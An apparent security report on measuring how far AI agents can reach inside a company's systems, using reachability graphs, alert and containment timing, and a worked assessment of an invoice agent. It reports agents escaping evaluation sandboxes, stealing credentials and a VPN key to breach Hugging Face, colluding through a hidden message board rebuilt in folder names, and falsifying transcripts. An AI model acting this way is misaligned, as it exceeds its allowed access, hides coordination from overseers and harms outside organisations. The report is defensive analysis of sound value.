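The simple calculation from earlier in the report needs two more rules to cover what happened at Hugging Face. In that calculation, an agent collects credentials but the routes never change. The agents' outside machine had no direct route into Hugging Face's clusters. They created new routes by stealing a key for the company's private network and enrolling the machine. One missing rule is that an agent gains every route the private network offers if it holds a key for the network and can contact the service that admits new devices.

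The other rule is that the graph should have an arrow from each signing key to every account whose tokens it can sign. A system uses a signing key to mark tokens as genuine, so an agent that steals the key can make its own tokens. Without these arrows, a company might revoke every stolen token and believe it had contained the agent, while the agent made more.

Revoking every stolen credential also requires knowing what the agents took. They had encoded the data they sent out, and noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. A graph could help even after an attack, because it lists every credential the agents could have found on each system they entered, and the company could revoke all of those without waiting to decode the logs.

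### What the graph would have missed

Unknown flaws are the easiest gap to handle, because an assessor can assume a failure without knowing its cause. At OpenAI, staff found a flaw, blocked it and rebuilt the service, and the agents found another one within two days. Fixing one flaw in a service that faces a capable agent may therefore be a reason to expect others, rather than to stop assuming a failure.

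Exposed credentials are harder to identify in advance. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset. OpenAI's configuration records would not list these credentials, and Hugging Face's account records would not show that users had exposed them. Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets beforehand, but credentials are also exposed on other websites. For example, the agents found one for another company's storage service in an archive of publicly posted text.

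Once a graph includes the open internet, the set of systems an agent can reach has no useful upper limit, because the agent can try any system that accepts a leaked credential and nobody can list all of them. The assessor should probably report internet access as a separate result, with its own estimate of harm to outsiders, instead of trying to count those systems.

#### Agents that share what they find

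Agents can share access with one another, but most assessments consider one agent at a time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent posted 14 user credentials for others to use, and agents in separate runs later reused a production credential that another agent had extracted.

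Sharing can extend the agents' reach beyond anything they could reach separately. Let *R*(*H*) be the reachable set for an agent that starts with the credentials and routes in *H*. If two agents start with *H*₁ and *H*₂ and share everything, then

*R*(*H*₁ ∪ *H*₂) ⊇ *R*(*H*₁) ∪ *R*(*H*₂).

The left side can be larger because one agent may have the route to a system while the other has the credential. Suppose the wholesaler runs a second agent that has the HR password but no route to any of the six systems. Separately, the second agent reaches none of them and the invoice agent reaches four. If the second agent leaves the password where the invoice agent can read it, the invoice agent can use it to log in to the HR system, which it already has a route to, and together they reach five.

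Sharing also makes rare discoveries matter more. If each agent has a chance *q* of finding an unknown flaw, and *n* agents look for it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a method, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will find it. Once one agent posts the method, all the others can use it. The true figure could be much lower because copies of the same model are not independent and may all overlook the same flaw. On the other hand, METR found agents dividing up the work and sometimes risking failure at their own task to get information for the group, which independent agents would not do.

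OpenAI could have foreseen the message board from permission records, because the agents did not need to exploit a flaw to create the original one. Their shared credential let them write files that others could read. After OpenAI removed that credential, the agents started a new board by putting messages in folder names. METR found that this took only the permissions an agent needed to install packages. An assessor should therefore check whether an agent can leave anything on any shared service that another agent can see, including a file name.

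The agents also kept tools and messages outside their own environments, which helped them continue. In the extracts posted by skybrian, Hugging Face describes an attacker that ran code in short-lived environments, each started from scratch, and continued by rebuilding its tools every time. For a group like this, the time limit in the blast radius should be the time until defenders stop the group and clear its shared storage, which may be longer than any one agent's run.

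#### Hindsight

Someone who already knows how an attack happened can easily draw a graph that predicts it. The connector's credential stands out now, but in July it was one of many in Hugging Face's clusters, and a graph would probably have included many paths that the agents never tried. In a fairer test, an analyst who knew nothing about the attack would use Hugging Face's configuration from 10 July to calculate the reachable set from one worker, and someone else would compare that set with the access the agents gained. Without such a test, the case is good evidence that the records contained the path, but much weaker evidence that anyone would have noticed it in time.

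The agents' own records can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. All the falsification it saw was minor. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. An investigator comparing a graph with an agent's actual reach should still rely on the logs of the systems the agent entered wherever possible, as Hugging Face did when it checked the agents' logs from the outside machine against its own platform's records.

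### Three other cases

OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August. Going by the months alone, the delay was between 32 and 91 days. The public probably found out later still, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI had just disclosed activity by its agents on US government websites.

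On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a comparable problem with its own tests. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In one case, a malicious software package that a model had published ran on 15 systems. A graph based on the intended test settings would presumably have shown no route to these organisations, while one based on the actual settings could have. If the 15 systems ran the package because other people chose to install it, even a graph of the actual settings could not have predicted them.

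The nine-second deletion Jarmak describes was a much simpler failure, because the coding agent's credentials gave it access to both the live database and its backups. The graph would have only two arrows, one to each. An assessor could find the problem in a few minutes without assuming an unknown flaw or a determined attacker.

Detection could not have saved that database, because no analyst can read an alert, recognise the problem and stop an agent in nine seconds. *S*(*t*), the chance that containment takes longer than *t*, is practically 1 at nine seconds. The company could have limited the harm only by arranging the credentials differently beforehand. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents needed hours to get from one worker to several clusters, so a faster response could have stopped them.

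The cases also show how badly a disclosure date can stand in for a detection date:

| Case | Unauthorised activity began | Company noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | 11 July | Probably 13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI's second escape | 8 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | August | Probably September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | As early as April | By 30 July | 30 July |

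Estimating detection time from disclosure dates alone would give five days for Hugging Face, about twice the true figure. For OpenAI's second escape, the error would be only two days out of 13, so no standard correction would work for both. For Anthropic, the disclosure date gives only an upper limit of about four months, since the company must have known by then.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

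A company deciding whether to deploy an agent cannot use the published cases to calculate how often agents cause incidents like these. The cases don't give the total number of incidents, nor do they give the number of agents in use or the total hours they ran.

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and then discloses it. Suppose four incidents are public. If companies detect half of all incidents and disclose a tenth of those, about 80 occurred. If they detect 90% and disclose half of those, about nine did. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The number of agents in use is at least as uncertain.

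The chance of disclosure also depends on who was harmed, because a company has less reason to publish anything when its agents damage only its own systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, which made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent once it found out. The June compromise of OpenAI's package service had no outside victim to report it. OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw on 6 July, but the public might not have learned that agents had controlled the service for nine days if the later agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

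The Hugging Face case doesn't give a failure rate either, although the number of agents is roughly known. The 700 agents that joined the attack would be 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. But both percentages treat the 700 as separate failures, when most of them joined something that other agents had started. Without the message board, the number that joined might have been close to zero, so for most purposes this should be counted as one incident.

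OpenAI and Anthropic were also testing whether their models could hack, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. An agent that processes invoices has a different task, different instructions and usually less time to work on a single problem. It may go wrong much less often, but it may also make mistakes that a cyber evaluation would not reveal, such as paying the same invoice twice.

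A company can better estimate the rate of unauthorised actions from its own records, because it knows how many times its agents ran. It can count the runs that included an unauthorised action, even a harmless one. The count would exclude anything the company's monitoring missed, but it would cover the company's own agents, credentials and tasks.

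## A worked assessment of one agent

A full assessment of the wholesaler's invoice agent takes seven steps, and nobody at the company can supply all the inputs alone.

| Step | Input | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the agent and the harms | Its job, its hours, and what the company most fears | The finance manager who owns the agent |
| 2. Collect records | Accounts, stored credentials, network routes | Identity, application and network administrators |
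| 3. Calculate reach | The records from step 2 | The assessor |
| 4. Check sample paths | Test logins and connections | A tester, with each system owner's consent |
| 5. Assume failures | Which controls might not hold | Security engineers |
| 6. Estimate times and alerts | How fast the agent moves and who would notice | The tester and the analysts who read alerts |
| 7. Report ranges | All of the above | The assessor, to the finance director who accepts the risk |

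The finance manager writes down the agent's job and hours, and notes that it can submit up to £50,000 of payments a night. (All the wholesaler's figures are invented for this example.) She most fears false payments, disclosure of customer records and loss of the backups.

She should also ask whether the job needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise companies to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping them. Ordinary software could match most invoices and leave only the exceptions to the agent. That would give the agent fewer chances to make a mistake but do little to prevent manipulation, because an attacker could still reach the agent by sending an invoice that doesn't match anything.

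### Reach and sample checks

The company's graph shows that the agent can access four of the six systems: the invoice application, the file server, the backup server and the customer database. It has no credential for the HR system and no route to payroll.

One wrong record can add or hide several systems, so a tester checks the steps on which the most depends. The tester doesn't have to run the agent or open anyone's data:

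- From the agent's host, connect to the file server and disconnect before logging in.
- Log in to the file server with the account stored in the invoice application, and open a marker file that the assessor put there.
- From the file server, log in to the backup server with the shared key, and leave without touching a backup.
- Try to connect to payroll from the agent's host and from each of the four systems. Every attempt should fail.

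If the analysts on duty don't know about the test, it also gives the first evidence of which logins set off alerts. OpenAI recommends a further test that involves hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful material, tracing them to the system they affect, and confirming that some control limits the result. For this test, the wholesaler could email an invoice with hidden instructions to a copy of its agent connected to a dummy payment system.

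The security engineers then choose which controls to assume have failed. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may be able to exploit software flaws and weak security controls, so this step applies even without an outside attacker. As before, the agent reaches five systems if either the HR login check or the blocking around payroll fails, and six if both fail.

### Adding time

The tester tells the agent to get as far as it can on a copy of the network, and times it. Suppose it enters the four systems 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes after its first unauthorised action. These times replace the rougher ones in the first timing example. The alert chances are the company's earlier estimates, and any alert fires when the agent enters the system. The last two columns give the chance that the agent gets into each system, depending on how long containment takes after the first alert.

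| System | Time to reach | Chance of an alert | Containment takes 4 hours | Containment takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice application | 10 min | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| File server | 30 min | 20% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Backup server | 60 min | 30% | 1 | 0.76 |
| Customer database | 120 min | 40% | 1 | 0.532 |
| Expected number of systems | | | 4 | 3.24 |

The earliest possible alert comes at 10 minutes and containment takes four hours, so the company stops the agent at 250 minutes at best. By then the agent has been in the customer database for over two hours.

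With 15-minute containment, any alert stops the agent before it gets to the next system, because each further system takes at least another 20 minutes. The agent therefore enters a system only if every earlier alert failed to fire. For the file server the chance is 0.95, for the backup server 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and for the customer database 0.76 × 0.70 = 0.532. The expected number of systems is the sum:

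1 + 0.95 + 0.76 + 0.532 = 3.242.

The agent will most likely reach all four systems (53%), which the average does not show. It stops at three 23% of the time, at two 19%, and at one 5%.

Responding 16 times as fast saves about three-quarters of a system on average. Going faster still would save nothing, since even an instant response leaves 3.24. The company loses most of its chances because the alerts don't fire, and a quick response can't help with an alert that never came. Intermediate response times give intermediate results:

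| Containment after the first alert | Expected systems |
|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | 3.24 |
| 45 minutes | 3.48 |
| 75 minutes | 3.76 |
| 110 minutes or more | 4 |

On the ordinary weeknight described earlier, the wholesaler took about seven hours from the first alert, which puts it in the bottom row.

These figures apply to a manipulated agent heading for valuable systems. An agent that malfunctions or works against the company would need its own times and alert probabilities. All the figures assume that the agent has already gone wrong. The company needs to know how likely that is to decide how much to spend, but not to compare ways of limiting the damage, because the likelihood scales the expected damage equally under each option.

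### Comparing remedies

The company could remove the file-server account from the invoice application, or block the route from the file server to the backup server. Either change works with slow or fast containment:

| Change | Expected systems, 4 hours | Expected systems, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.24 |
| Block the route from files to backup | 2 | 1.95 |
| Remove the file-server account | 1 | 1 |

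The agent can't get past the invoice application without the account. If the route is blocked instead, the agent can still get into the file server and find the shared key, but it can't use the key anywhere.

Removing access works better here because it doesn't depend on an alert firing or on anyone reading it. To get the count down to two through detection alone, the company would need the alerts at both the file server and the backup server to fire about 95% of the time, up from 20% and 30% now. This assumes 15-minute containment and that the invoice application's alert still fires 5% of the time.

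Both changes could disrupt existing systems. The invoice application presumably uses the account for something, such as filing copies of invoices, so the company would have to give it a new account that can write to a single folder and read nothing. Blocking the route could stop the file server's nightly backup, unless the company has the backup server open the connection and fetch the files.

Another option is to block the agent's network access by default and permit only the connections it needs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this in interim advice, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The invoice agent has no reason to connect to the file server or the HR system, so restricting its host in this way also leaves only one system within reach. The agent can still find the file-server account, but it has no network route to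 the server where it could use it.

The remedies differ in what defeats them. Each row below assumes one thing has gone wrong, and the numbers are systems reached with slow containment:

| What goes wrong | Remove the account | Block files to backup | Restrict the agent's host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The agent finds another way to log in to the file server | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The HR login check fails | 2 | 3 | 1 |
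| A firewall lets traffic into payroll | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The firewall doesn't enforce the new block | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The second row is a serious possibility, because an old email in the agent's mailbox may contain a file-server password. Changing the removed account's password makes old copies of that password useless, but passwords for other accounts would still work. If the company removes the account and restricts the host, the count stays at one in every row. The agent would then need both a new credential and a firewall mistake to get further.

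#### What detection is still for

These counts come from the graph, and a remedy chosen from the graph closes only the paths drawn on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw missing from the graph lets the agent into the file server even after both changes, and that it can continue from there. With slow containment, the expected count is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. With 15-minute containment, if the agent's timing and the alerts are as before, it is 1 + 0.1 × 2.242, or about 1.22.

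The difference is small on average, but in the one case in ten where the path exists, only detection limits the damage. An alert on the file server can fire no matter how the agent got in. Decoy credentials have the same advantage. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC recommended them against attackers' agents in November 2026, partly because they use up an agent's time and attempts.

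### Varying the inputs

The alert probabilities and times are guesses or come from a few trials, so the assessor should recalculate with other values. In the table, containment stays at 15 minutes and access is unchanged.

| Change in the estimates | Expected systems |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 3.24 |
| Every alert is twice as likely | 2.66 |
| Analysts recognise only half the alerts | 3.60 |
| The log collector is down for 10% of incidents | 3.32 |
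| The alerts are related in some unknown way | 3.15 to 3.45 |
| The agent moves ten times as fast | 4 |

The last row matters most because an agent that needs only 1, 3, 6 and 12 minutes reaches the customer database before 15-minute containment can stop it, even if the first alert fires. Since models keep getting faster at this kind of work, the company should probably not rely on the figure of 3.24 for long.

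In every row, removing the account leaves one system and blocking the route leaves at most two. Removing access therefore works better than responding faster, even if the times or alert chances are wrong, unless alerts are nearly perfect. An error in the graph can overturn this conclusion, as the emailed password shows, so searching the mailbox for passwords is a better use of the assessor's remaining time than refining the alert chances.

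Detection helps somewhat more against a slower agent, provided the alerts are just as likely to fire. If each step took ten times as long, even four-hour containment would reduce the expected count to 3.29, almost as low as with 15-minute containment of the faster agent.

### Weighing systems by harm

A count gives a payment system and a folder of old price lists the same weight. The assessor needs to ask of each system how sensitive its data is, whether the agent can change anything, whether the company can undo the change, and how long recovery would take. At the wholesaler, the owners might answer as follows:

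| System | Worst the agent could do | Recovery | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice application | Pay false invoices up to the nightly cap | Weeks, and only if a bank recalls the money | £50,000 |
| File server | Read contracts, delete files | A day from backups, but nobody can undo the reading | £30,000 |
| Backup server | Delete the backups | Weeks to build up new ones; old versions are gone | £100,000 |
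| Customer database | Copy or delete 40,000 customers' records | Two days for deletion if backups survive; none for copying | £400,000 |

With slow containment the total is £580,000. With 15-minute containment the expected harm is

£50,000 + 0.95 × £30,000 + 0.76 × £100,000 + 0.532 × £400,000 = £367,300.

Fast containment cuts the number of affected systems by 19% but the harm by 37%, because it gives the most protection to the systems reached later, and in this case those are the most harmful to lose. If the invoice application held the customer records, fast containment would reduce the harm by much less.

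Weighting also changes how the two original remedies compare. With slow containment, blocking the route from files to backup leaves £80,000 of harm and removing the account leaves £50,000. If there is a chance *m* that the mailbox holds another password for the file server, removing the account leaves 1 + 3*m* systems on average, against two for the block. By count, removing the account is therefore better unless *m* is above one in three. In money, it leaves £50,000 + *m* × £530,000, against £80,000 for the block, so the block is better once *m* passes about 6%. When *m* is between those two thresholds, an assessor who worked only from counts would recommend the wrong remedy.

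Giving the invoice application a read-only account would stop the agent from deleting files, but the agent could still read the shared key and use it to reach other systems. Read-only access to a system that stores credentials can therefore lead to write access elsewhere.

Adding the four amounts is not enough, because the harms are connected. The agent enters the backup server before the customer database, so if it deletes both, there is nothing to restore from. Jarmak's nine-second deletion was this kind of loss. The assessor should price the combined loss as well as each separate harm.

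Time inside a system matters as well. Suppose copying the whole customer database takes two hours. With four-hour containment, the agent finishes copying at 240 minutes, 10 minutes before the earliest moment anyone could stop it. With 15-minute containment, it gets in 53% of the time. Then 40% of the time an alert fires on entry and it copies only an eighth of the records, and otherwise it copies all of them:

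0.532 × (0.40 × 0.125 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.346.

The expected share of records copied is about 35%. The alert on the database prevents almost a fifth of the records from being copied, although it did not change the count of systems.

The finance director needs the results as ranges. The £400,000 is based on an assumed £10 per customer record, and the total would range from £380,000 to £980,000 at £5 to £20 per record.

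| Result | Now | After removing the account and restricting the host |
|---|---|---|
| Systems within known access | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Systems if any one listed control fails | Up to 5 | 1 |
| Harm with slow containment | £380,000 to £980,000 | £50,000 |

The remaining £50,000 of exposure comes from the invoice application, which the agent has to use. Network changes can't remove it, and detection will rarely help, because paying a false invoice takes seconds and looks like the agent's normal work. OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to where an action takes effect, for example in the payment system. The wholesaler could lower the nightly cap or require a person to approve the first payment to any new bank account.

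### Access that outlasts the agent

The 15-minute case assumes that stopping the agent ends its access, but copied credentials keep working until they expire or somebody changes them. Suppose the alert at the backup server fires at 60 minutes and the company stops the agent at 75. By then it may hold all four credentials in the graph:

| Credential | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| Invoice token | After eight hours, unless someone revokes it |
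| File-server account | About 30 minutes after staff start changing the password |
| Database password | A day later, once staff have updated every program that uses it |
| Shared key | Two days later, once staff have replaced it on both the backup server and payroll |

If the agent stops at time *T* and its credentials stop working at times *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, its access ends at

max(*T*, *v*₁, *v*₂, …).

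The wholesaler needs two days to change the exposed credentials, because one of them is a key that also opens payroll, a system the agent never reached. Until the company changes that key, anyone who has it and a suitable route can use it. That includes the same agent the next night, if it left the key in its working folder and the company restarted it too soon. The second run would not have to search for the key and could reach the customer database in minutes. The company should therefore change the credentials and clear the folder before restarting the agent.

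A credential broker, a service that issues short-lived credentials when software needs them, reduces the problem. OpenAI warns that a broker can stop issuing new credentials, but responders still have to deal with the tokens already issued. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests a stronger arrangement, in which a proxy adds the credential to each request and the agent never sees it. The invoice agent would then have no token to copy. The proxy would protect only the credentials the company meant the agent to use, not the shared key on the file server.

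Containment within fifteen minutes at 01:00 also requires software to act, because nobody is awake to do it. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to well-defined actions approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers do, because they risk breaking things, so they should automate the lowest-risk actions first. At the wholesaler, stopping the invoice agent carries little risk, since the worst result of a false alarm is that some suppliers wait a day. Disabling the shared key at night could stop the backups and the payroll run. The software could therefore stop the agent automatically, but wake somebody to deal with the key.

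### Comparison with OpenAI and the NCSC

OpenAI's August guide has five groups of questions for assessing an agent. The NCSC published its advice on 20 August, and will eventually replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Together they cover most of the procedure:

| Part of the assessment | OpenAI | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
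| Harms | Which outcomes are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards? | Decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and set red lines it must not cross |
| Reach | Which systems, credentials, data and outside destinations can it get to? | List networks and services it can access directly or indirectly, and count its credentials |
| Influence | Which untrusted inputs can affect its plans or choice of tools? | Examine its instructions and tools, and don't rely on prompts alone |
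| Failed controls | What independent limit holds if it is mistaken or manipulated? | Expect that it may find flaws in its sandbox, and use several layers |
| Time | No question about speed | Monitor in near real time, and be able to halt it immediately |

The NCSC counts API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. This list is broader than the credentials a company deliberately gives an agent, and it fits the evidence from Heat-ray and Powell that an administrator's session can matter more than any stored password.

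Neither list covers how long the agent needs to reach each system or how long staff need to stop it. A company could answer every question well and still not know whether its monitoring could protect the customer database. The ability to halt an agent immediately is also less useful if nobody reads the alert for six hours.

The NCSC comes closest to dealing with this when it advises running agents during office hours at first, then moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. At the wholesaler, running the agent during the day might cut containment time from four hours to 15 minutes without any new software. But Ngo's session records show that administrators sign in more during the day, so the agent's host may expose more credentials then. The company could avoid this conflict by keeping administrators off that host while the agent is running.

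The NCSC's advice on stopping an agent also goes further than the wholesaler's calculation. It advises companies to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as end the process. Cutting the model connection prevents new requests from reaching the harness, but a deletion script that is already running may continue.

The first question in the NCSC's advice is how much autonomy the agent needs, which comes before any question a graph can answer. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, considers it the best part of the advice. Limiting autonomy doesn't necessarily limit access, though. If a person approves every payment, the invoice agent can't complete a false one alone, but it can still log in to the file server, which doesn't require approval.

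### When to repeat the assessment

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. Some of these changes happen without a decision by anyone at the company using the agent. For example, a supplier's update may give a read-only connector write access. OpenAI advises keeping the new function switched off until its owner has reviewed it.

Many changes that matter are made without altering the agent itself. For example, an HR manager might save a password in a spreadsheet, a network engineer might open a route for a new printer, or an analyst might exempt the agent's account from a rule that triggers too many alerts. Staff departures matter too. A marketing executive at the security firm Mimecast argues in TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that companies should include agents' credentials in the checks they run when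 employees leave, because an agent may otherwise keep using the access of someone who left months ago.

Nobody will remember to report all of this to the assessor. But the reachability calculation takes seconds on a network this small, so the wholesaler can collect the records and run it every night, and call in a person only when the answer changes. The slower parts need their own triggers:

- **A new model or new instructions:** time the agent again and repeat the test with the doctored invoice.
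- **A change in monitoring or staffing:** estimate the alert chances and containment times again.
- **New data or a higher payment cap:** ask the system's owner for a new estimate of harm.
- **An incident, including a harmless one:** compare what the agent reached with what the graph predicted, and look for the missing record.

The nightly run covers only what the records contain. It will miss a password in a newly arrived email unless the company also searches the mailbox. That search may be the most useful check for the wholesaler to add.
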